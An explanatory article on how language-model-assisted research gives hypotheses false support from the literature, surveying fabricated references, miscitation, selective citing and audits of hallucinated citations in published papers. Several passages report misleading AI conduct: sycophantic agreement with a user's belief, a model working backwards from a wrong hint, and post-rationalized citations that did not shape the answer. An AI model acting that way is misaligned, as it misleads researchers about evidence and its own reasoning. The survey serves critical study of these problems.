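# How AI-assisted research can give a hypothesis false support from the literature

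## How a hypothesis gains apparent support from the literature

Scientists support a claim by citing earlier papers, which readers can check if they doubt the claim. Researchers increasingly use language models for part of this work. These are AI systems trained to continue text, and they can answer questions, write prose and operate search tools. According to an analysis cited in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), an estimated 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing help from a language model, and such help extends to reference lists. A hypothesis developed this way can have a long reference list but very little evidence to support it.

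*Micropublications*, a proposal for a machine-readable record of scientific claims, describes the question behind any citation as "on what grounds is this statement made?" The cited paper may only cite an older one, but the chain should eventually end at data and a description of how they were collected. The data should also have been produced independently of the person making the claim. A doctor who believes in a drug can cite a trial as evidence because the trial could have gone against the drug and the doctor's belief did not influence the result. Evidence that somebody fabricated, distorted or selected to agree with the doctor lacks this independence, so it adds little to the doctor's own opinion, however many sources are cited.

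### Three routes to unearned support

Hypothesis laundering means making a hypothesis look independently supported by the literature by inventing the support, misreading it or selecting it to fit. Suppose a writer believes that painting hospital wards green gets surgical patients home sooner. (The hypothesis and all the studies in this example are imaginary.)

The writer might cite a trial of 400 patients that never took place, complete with authors, journal and page numbers. A reference to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference, and if a language model invented it, it is also a hallucinated reference. The writer might also cite a real paper that does not support the claim, which is a miscitation. For example, the paper may have measured how calm patients felt in green rooms but not how long they stayed in hospital. Finally, if three of ten trials of ward colour found shorter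 stays and seven found no difference, a writer who cites only the three is selecting evidence one-sidedly, even if each is described correctly. Some trials of an ineffective treatment will show a benefit by chance, so the three results may not reflect a real effect.

Readers need a different check for each. Searching for the 400-patient trial will usually expose it, and opening the paper about calmness will expose the miscitation. The three accurate citations would pass both checks, and the reader would have to repeat the whole search to learn about the other seven trials. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the references of 2.5 million papers for titles that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider miscitation more common and harder to detect, but the audit did not measure it.

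A hypothesis can gain false support from the literature without anyone intending to deceive. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, gives an example from the lecturer's own work. The lecturer regularly cited three twin studies showing a strong genetic component in children's language disorders, but for a year or two left out a 2005 study that had found something very different. The lecturer knew its findings well and had collaborated with the people who produced them, but noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review. After forming a clear view, the lecturer had trouble remembering results that disagreed with it.

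### A conjecture that became a fact without AI

Miscitation and one-sided selection are well documented in research done without language models. In the classic case, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced every citation behind one belief about a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis (*How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, 2009). The belief was that β amyloid, the protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles had stated this or something similar.

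Greenberg searched 766 papers from PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules in this disease. He recorded what each one claimed and which papers it cited in support. Of the 675 citations in the resulting network, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

Only ten of the papers in the dispute contained the experimental data on which the belief depended. Four supported it, but all four came from a single laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave a count of the muscle fibres that showed the protein. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the data in these ten papers. The laboratory that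 produced them also wrote two of the critical papers and never cited one of them again, although its members cited other experimental data on β amyloid 104 times.

The belief then grew without new data, which Greenberg calls amplification. He counted citation paths, or chains of citations linking one paper to the next, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. About 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by one research group. A reader who came across the claim in 2007 would have seen hundreds of papers that agreed with it, but their support rested on four papers from one laboratory.

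Citation also changed what the papers appeared to have found. One team found no trace of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this work as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. A more specific conjecture, that the protein accumulates before any other abnormality appears, came to be stated as fact through citation alone, with no intervening experiment. An early paper had stated that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 27 papers that presented the conjecture as hypothesis, likelihood or fact, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that made no statement about timing. Eight of nine funded grant proposals that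 Greenberg obtained contained similar distortions, and some used them to justify the request for money.

Greenberg ran no experiments on the disease, so the belief may still be true. He also studied only one belief, and deciding whether a sentence supports a claim takes judgement (a colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers). But when he simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical data then available, five of the six neglected papers became authorities alongside the supportive ones. One-sided citing seems to have been enough to make the literature appear to agree. Many of the people who cited this way may not have known about the critical data, because no review article mentioned them.

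Later studies have found the same pattern in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's approach to 51 studies of an operation that removes bowel-cancer growths from the lungs, and describes a "frenzy of mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs". An article that questioned the operation received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports a milder effect in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Publications that reported harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

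### How a language model produces a reference from memory

Inventing a reference used to take some effort, but a language model can do it in seconds because of how it produces text. During training, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. This doesn't give the model a catalogue of papers. If a user asks for a paper on some subject, the model calculates which fragment of text is likely to come first, adds it, and repeats the calculation with that fragment included. This produces a surname common in the field, a second surname, a year, a title built from the words of the request, and a journal that publishes such papers. Unless the model has a search tool, it doesn't look anything up during this process.

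A language model reproduces the reference for a famous paper well, because the same names, title and journal occur together thousands of times in its training text. For an obscure paper, it fills the gaps with parts of related references. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis and received a neatly formatted reference to a 2010 article that does not exist. Some of the author names came from one real study and the start of the title from another. The journal was real, but the rest of the title and the numbers were made up.

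Niimi then checked 100 references by hand. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, but co-authors and journal names stayed inaccurate until a paper had around a thousand citations. The accuracy of the publication year showed no relation to citation count. Even for a well-known paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave a subtitle that reads as if it belonged to a survey article, apparently because several prominent papers on the subject have nearly the same name. The study is small, covering one model and one discipline, and citation counts are only a proxy for how often a reference appeared in the training data.

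A larger study points the same way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and gave each reference a quality score for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, the scores roughly followed a formula:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 on a topic with a million published works and about 0.40 on a topic with a hundred. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation, and the study is correlational. Smith co-founded the checking service that graded the references, although Smith's four co-authors tested it against human ratings without Smith's involvement. Most of the 38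 models did better on topics with more published work. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed almost no such link and got nearly all its references right on common and rare topics alike. However, it scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change. The general pattern matters for hypothesis laundering because a new hypothesis usually belongs to a small literature, where most models' memory tends to be worst.

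Language models often guess when they could decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, so nobody can work them out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Volume and page numbers are similarly arbitrary. The second reason is how developers grade their models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. When the team asked three popular models without web search for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

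Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also provides some evidence from the internal activity of one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that the model declines to answer by default, and that a signal for a familiar name or subject switches this default off. The signal can misfire when a name is familiar but the model has nothing else stored about the person, and the model then invents a plausible answer. The method captures only part of what the model computes, even on short questions, but such misfires would fit the observation that invented references so often carry real names.

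An AI model produces a hallucinated reference by selecting whatever a genuine one would be likely to contain, so the reference looks right and lacks the usual signs of carelessness, such as a garbled format or an implausible journal. Nature (2026) reported that Cabanac, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, came across a reference to his own work that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. He suspected that an AI system had generated the reference. Even a search may not reveal that a reference is false. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that do not exist, which are listed only because other papers cite them.

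Fabricated references appear to arise mainly when somebody asks a model for support. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models the same questions with and without a request for references. With the request, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references failed a database check, depending on the model. Without it, 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. Naser's software looked only for formal citations, so it would have missed vague claims such as "studies have found".

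### What changes when the model can search

Many systems now use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from a search engine or database and add the text to the model's input before it answers. This removes the main cause of fabrication, because the model no longer has to recall that a paper exists. However, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model connected to a database can still invent or corrupt names and titles while copying out the search results.

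An AI system can cite documents that did not shape its answer. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes systems that retrieve and cite sources while they write from systems that write an answer first and look for citations afterwards. Writing first takes less computation, but the answer is written without the sources and may not match them. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the citations that models had written with ones chosen by a similarity rule. For models that were already good at attribution, the new citations scored worse on both measures of citation quality.

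A system that retrieves documents first can also produce an answer without regard to them and then search them for support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. The researchers tested one model, Command R+, and treated its citing a document that merely happened to contain the answer's wording as a sign of post-rationalization. They conjectured that the behaviour was common. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with a control that the earlier method lacked and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents whose training rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they came from, and one did slightly worse.

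An unfaithful citation may still point to a passage that supports the answer. Such a citation probably does little harm when a factual question has one right answer. But when a hypothesis is disputed, the literature usually contains a passage that looks close enough to support whichever conclusion the answer reaches, so a citation chosen to fit the answer shows only that such a passage exists.

### Writing the text first and finding the citations afterwards

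People can also write first and look for sources afterwards. Textbooks tell researchers to begin with a question, search the literature, judge the quality of what they find, weigh conflicting results and only then write. A language model makes it easy to ask for a polished paragraph first and then look for a paper to cite for each sentence.

Suppose the draft states that green wards shorten recovery. The writer types this into a search engine, which returns papers with similar wording, and cites one whose abstract seems to fit. The writer may well accept the paper about calmness and can easily miss the seven trials that found no difference, having never looked for them. If the search finds nothing, the writer can ask the model for a reference. All three routes to hypothesis laundering are open at this point. Under the textbook order, a contrary study could have changed the sentence, but here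 the writer keeps the sentence and searches until something fits.

This habit also predates AI. Greenberg found 17 papers on animal and cell experiments whose rationale depended on the β amyloid claim, and 31 of their 32 citations to the experimental data went to the four supportive papers. Language models now let people produce fluent drafts on subjects they hardly know, where they will have trouble noticing what is missing.

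The draft may also start from the writer's own opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. Training on human ratings seems to be part of the cause, since raters prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in explaining why models hallucinate. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a wrong hint about the answer, they saw it work backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead there. A literature review is quite different from arithmetic, but a user who asks for evidence that green wards shorten recovery gives the model a similar hint.

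## Tests that ask language models for references

The most direct way to measure how often language models invent references is to ask for some and look each one up. A researcher might ask a model for a short literature review with at least five scholarly sources, then search library databases for the title of each reference. The fabrication rate is the share of references that match no real work.

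Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, ran an early and much-cited test. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year student essays, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for the papers' 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites, and counted a reference as real if its title and authors were close to those of an actual work. If they found nothing, they browsed the journal issue where the article should have appeared. By this standard, GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Nearly all the references to invented articles named a real journal.

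Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked models to reproduce the results of systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study on a medical question. The rates of hallucinated references were 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. Later papers still quote these figures, but the models are long out of date.

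### Unfamiliar topics and recent papers

Fabrication rates can differ widely between subjects, which a single average doesn't show. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders that have attracted different amounts of research. Of the 176 references, 35 did not exist. The share of fabricated references was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

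For each disorder, the team requested a general overview and a review of digital treatments. The narrower request clearly raised the rate only for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%). For body dysmorphic disorder, the general overview did slightly worse. The team generated only one review for each combination of disorder and request, so one unusually bad answer could explain such a difference. The effect of the disorder itself is more convincing because it agrees with the larger studies of models' memory by Niimi and by Smith and colleagues.

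Many of the invented references would also have passed a careless check. Of the 33 that came with a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an online publication, 21 had DOIs that worked but led to unrelated articles. In neurocritical care, a small specialty that treats life-threatening brain conditions, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. The fabricated references included randomised trials, meta-analyses and guideline updates, the kinds of evidence that doctors trust most.

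Naser compared four fields using 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models. The rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent advances than for the most influential papers. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, saw the same pattern with 13 models and 40 areas of computer science. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Much of the research from 2025 would have appeared too late to be in the models' training text. Unreliable references to recent work are a particular problem for someone with a new hypothesis, who usually needs the latest literature.

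### Why one test finds 11% and another 51%

GPT-5 invented 50.9% of its references in Xu and colleagues' test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini invented only 11.4% in Naser's. Larger models usually do better, so the gap is probably due to differences between the tests.

Xu and colleagues asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a named area. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and some of the prompts included a list of real papers to choose from. Those lists would explain why the fabrication rate was only about 42% across all of Naser's references, when it was 55.0% for requests for influential papers and 74.1% for requests for recent ones.

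Researchers also draw the line between a fabricated reference and a garbled one in different places. Naser's software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real publication and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were genuine. Counting all references in that range as real cuts the hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst of the ten models, from 56.8% to 22.8%. It also shrinks the gap between that model and the older Claude Haiku 3.5, which did better, from eight percentage points to less than four.

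*Citing Less Critically* (2026) gives a similar warning. Six models filled in missing citations in 63,944 scientific passages, and a publication database matched between 39.5% and 81.9% of the references, depending on the model. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles. It found that 28 were invented, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, and 21 were real works that the database match had missed. The database had failed to match 29.5% of GPT-5.1's references, so by that estimate the model invented less than a tenth of its references outright. For the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 of 100 unmatched titles were invented.

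Refusals also make the models harder to compare. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* gave each model biomedical passages with one reference removed and asked for the missing one. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. All but two of the 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests. Ministral 3B had the highest fabrication rate, 98.4%.

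This test was also unusually hard because, for 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabricated one from a published paper, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the sentence. The models rarely reproduced the fabricated reference and generally made up a different one.

The tests differ so much in design that a statement such as "language models invent 30% of their references" means little without the model, the subject and the wording of the request. Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests.

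### Results for newer models

Five of the 26 models in the biomedical test were first released in 2026. Together they fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26. No model gave an entirely correct reference more than 54.6% of the time. Most errors in references to real papers were in the author list, where models typically gave the right first author and invented the others.

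GPT-5.5 did better on an easier task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave the model the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The model had no access to search. They ran every request twice, once at a low reasoning setting and once at a high one. The share of references they could confidently match to a real publication rose from 78.3% at the low setting to 84.8% at the high setting. At the high setting, 8.5% were possible matches and 6.8% matched nothing, though some of those may exist outside the databases they checked.

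More reasoning therefore helps, but a list of 20 references would still include about three that the databases could not confirm. No one appears to have published fabrication rates yet for the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. The newest model in the biomedical test dates from May.

### Comparing memory with search

Models that search a collection of real papers invent far fewer references. OpenScholar, developed by Asai and colleagues, searches an index of 45 million papers before it answers. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) reports the OpenScholar developers' finding that a leading model without retrieval fabricated most of the papers it cited on biomedical questions, whereas OpenScholar did not. Fischer and colleagues also tested their own system, which searches a research group's private library, with 300 references to nonexistent papers. It never presented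 one as part of the library.

Commercial tools vary more. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, a 2024 comparison, found fewer invented details from Elicit and SciSpace, which are built for literature searches, than from ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical search service, returned some invented references. But Claude also found 21 real and relevant papers that neither PubMed nor the other AI tools found, which shows why people keep using these tools. PubMed found 31 that none of the AI tools did.

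Giving a model web search does not guarantee fewer fabricated references. When Xu and colleagues turned on web search and told the models to reason step by step, the fabrication rate did not change consistently.

### Dead links and invented links

Systems that search the web usually cite their sources as links. A link may be dead because the page has disappeared or because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished these cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their software requested each page much as a browser would. If the request failed, it looked for an archived copy from any date, and classified the dead link as stale if it found one and as invented if it didn't. The team did not count a page as dead if the website merely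 refused access, because academic publishers often block automated visitors.

They applied this method to answers that ten systems had already given to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches on a question, read the results and write a cited report. The other eight were models with a simpler search function.

| System | Links | Dead | Counted as invented |
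|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
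| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Together, the deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links and the simpler systems 4.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research group's links, so it largely determines the group's average. It invented links at almost three times the rate of Google's simpler system, while OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than any of OpenAI's simpler systems. With only two agents, and opposite results for each company, the comparison is better evidence about these particular products than about deep research in general. Rao and colleagues think OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect how it works.

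None of the roughly 110 dead links from the four simpler OpenAI systems had an archived copy. If these had all been real pages that went offline, at least a few would probably have been archived, so the systems seem to have generated some of the addresses rather than taken them from search results.

The number of links a system gives seems to be a poor guide to their quality. Google's agent gave about 113 links per task, of which about 15 appear to be invented, but OpenAI's agent gave far more links than GPT-4.1 and invented a smaller share. Rao and colleagues also put 2,177 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields, to three newer models and collected 168,021 links. GPT-5.1 returned 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 28, of which 9.4% were dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11, of which 4.2% were dead. These links came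 from each provider's record of the search, so a dead one is less likely to be invented than one in DRBench.

Rao and colleagues' rates for invented links, 3% to 13%, could be too high or too low, although the team describes them as conservative lower bounds. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and when such a page disappears, the method counts its link as invented. The archive's coverage also varies by language, which may affect the results for the Chinese tasks. The method can also miss an invented link if its address happens to match an archived one. In a further experiment, models that could test their links before answering brought the share of dead links below 1%.

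### A preference for papers that are already well known

The real papers that models suggest tend to be highly cited. Rao and colleagues describe two studies of this by Algaba and co-workers. In one, three models suggested references for citations removed from 166 machine-learning papers. The median citation count of the real papers they suggested was 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. In the other, GPT-4o produced 274,000 references for 10,000 papers across many disciplines, and about 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) also summarises this work and adds that the models favoured recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals. In Naser's test, the median citation count of the real references ranged from about 360 to 1,130 depending on the model, whereas a typical paper in those fields has between 50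 and 100 citations.

Memory probably explains much of this preference. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without requiring them to recall papers. The researchers collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, showed models 30 at a time, chosen at random, and asked them to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

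When given real papers to choose from, the models invented at most 1.2% of their references. But all 11 models, from three companies, chose unevenly. The 12 most popular papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice, and the models largely favoured the same papers. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each had been offered about 30 times. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, but this comparison is weak because one expert did most of the work.

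This experiment does not show that models prefer highly cited papers. The researchers chose only papers with 50 to 500 citations and did not test whether the models' favourites were cited more than the others. The models may have picked up the field's opinion of these papers during training, or they may simply favour the same kind of abstract. The preference also disappeared without the limit of ten, when the models cited most of the papers they were shown.

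Both kinds of preference could still affect a disputed hypothesis. In the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg studied, a model that favours highly cited work would tend to return the four supportive papers and omit the six that weakened or contradicted the belief. Asking several models would offer limited protection, because models that favour the same papers can also omit the same ones. Agreement between models is useful evidence that a paper exists. In Naser's test, 87.4% of the titles that two models produced independently were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one produced.

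### From a model's answer to an author's manuscript

These rates describe a model's answers before anyone has checked them. Prompting tests don't measure how often authors look up each reference or paste the whole list into a manuscript. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in only about 1% of the conference papers they examined, although every model they tested invented at least 14% of its references. Some of those papers were written before chatbots were common. Other authors may have found their references without a model, or caught the invented ones before publication. A prompting test cannot show how much each of these explains the difference.

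A test that only checks whether references exist also cannot show what kind of support the real ones provide. Suppose the writer who believes in green hospital wards asks a model for ten papers showing that these wards shorten recovery, finds that four do not exist and deletes them. The test would count the other six as successes. But the model chose them in response to a request for support, and nobody has yet read them to see what they found.

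## Audits of references in published papers and preprints

A fabricated reference reaches readers only if the author leaves it in the manuscript and the moderators, reviewers and editors let it through. Several teams have estimated how often this happens by looking up the references in finished papers. The two largest audits each covered about 2.5 million papers, and both found a steep rise in fabricated references since 2023. For biomedical papers, however, one estimate is more than twenty times the other because the teams had different ways of deciding that a reference was false.

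### Counting titles that no database contains

Zhao and colleagues used papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds the full text of biomedical journal articles, and the team took a random 10% sample of these. The papers date from January 2020 to August 2025 and contain 111 million references.

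The team checked only whether each title exists. Their software first searched a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of academic work, and matched 95.1% of the references, allowing for small spelling differences. GPT-4o-mini then removed news articles and other non-academic items and re-extracted titles that the software had read badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that a title passed if Google Scholar listed the paper itself or if at least three papers cited the same title.

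Many of the titles that failed every step still belong to real works, such as articles in small foreign-language journals. The team therefore did not label any single reference as hallucinated. They took the unmatched rate from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which had been fairly steady since 2020, as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. If 3 references in 1,000 were unmatched before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 are unmatched now, the estimate is 4 in 1,000, although nobody can tell which 4. The regression has this form:

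U = α + ε_t + γ_v + error

U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, and α is the baseline. The term γ_v adjusts for the journal or conference where the cited work supposedly appeared, because authors might cite more obscure journals than they used to. The term ε_t is the excess in month t compared with November 2022. Multiplying it by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of hallucinated references.

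| Collection | Papers audited | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The count for PubMed Central appears to cover the whole collection, since 0.27% of the references in the 10% sample would be only about 800 a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for all of 2025. Their data stop in August, so they extended an exponential growth curve to estimate the rest of the year.

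The method depends on the assumption that ordinary errors did not become more common after 2022. To test the result, eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share of references to works that did not exist agreed with the regression within the margin of error. That margin is about ten percentage points either way for 100 references, so the check supports the approximate size of the estimates but not their exact values.

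The true numbers are probably higher, because the team left out the 18% of references that had no title and would have counted a reference with a real title but invented authors as genuine.

### Who cites nonexistent works, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that the rise was spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few manuscripts full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were unmatched grew by only 0.1 percentage points over the period, while the share in which up to a tenth were unmatched grew by 3.6 points. The pattern was similar in the other collections, although on SSRN the share of heavily affected papers also grew by 2 points. Most affected papers therefore look normal, and a reader who checks three or four references at random will usually find that they exist.

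The team also compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none, adjusting for ordinary errors among the unmatched references. In the affected papers, the last author, who is often the senior one, had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in papers published per year. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates of unmatched references than papers by large teams. Less experienced authors may be worse at spotting a reference that doesn't belong, and a lone author has no colleague to notice it. The data cannot separate these explanations.

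Authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than authors in comparable real references to match any known researcher. Those who did match were unusually prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name.

In papers with invented references, the genuine references also leaned towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It agrees with the prompting tests in which models favoured well-known papers, and suggests that deleting the invented references would not leave a fair selection of the literature.

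### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv has no peer review, but its moderators turn some manuscripts away. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of these rejected submissions and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all the nonexistent references were in manuscripts that passed. The moderators do not set out to check reference lists, and some decide after reading little more than the title and abstract. The figure therefore shows how much gets past a screen designed for other faults.

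The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their later journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

The 85.3% applies only to manuscripts that a journal accepted, so it excludes any paper that an editor rejected because of its references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report evidence that such rejections are common. Grounded AI, which sells reference screening to publishers, told them that its software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. The editor of one political economy journal rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Editors may therefore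 stop many of the worst manuscripts while leaving the references in accepted ones largely unchanged.

### Nonexistent works that appear in Google Scholar

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. These include old books that aren't online, but also works that somebody invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes an entry for a paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). At least two real papers cite it, but the researchers could find no such paper by the named authors at that meeting, nor any paper with a similar title.

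Zhao and colleagues found that references that can be traced only to such an entry or to another paper's reference list have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some may be real works that are hard to find, but the timing matches the rise in hallucinated references.

An author can now copy a nonexistent reference from a search engine without using a language model, and a second author who looks it up may take the search engine's entry as confirmation that the paper exists. This resembles the amplification that Greenberg described, except that the chain of citations ends at a paper nobody wrote. These entries also weaken the audits, because under Zhao and colleagues' rule an invented title counts as real once three papers have cited it.

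### The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They audited 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the part of PubMed Central that is free to reuse. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many references in PubMed Central carry an identifier that links them to a database record. The team's software compared each of these references with its record. If the two disagreed, and a series of filters for false alarms did not exclude the reference, the software searched for it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and otherwise recorded an ordinary error in the identifier.

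They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The share had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. As in Zhao and colleagues' audit, most affected papers had few fabricated references (91% had one or two). In the most extreme case the letter describes, a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Each of the 18 was attributed to real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow subject.

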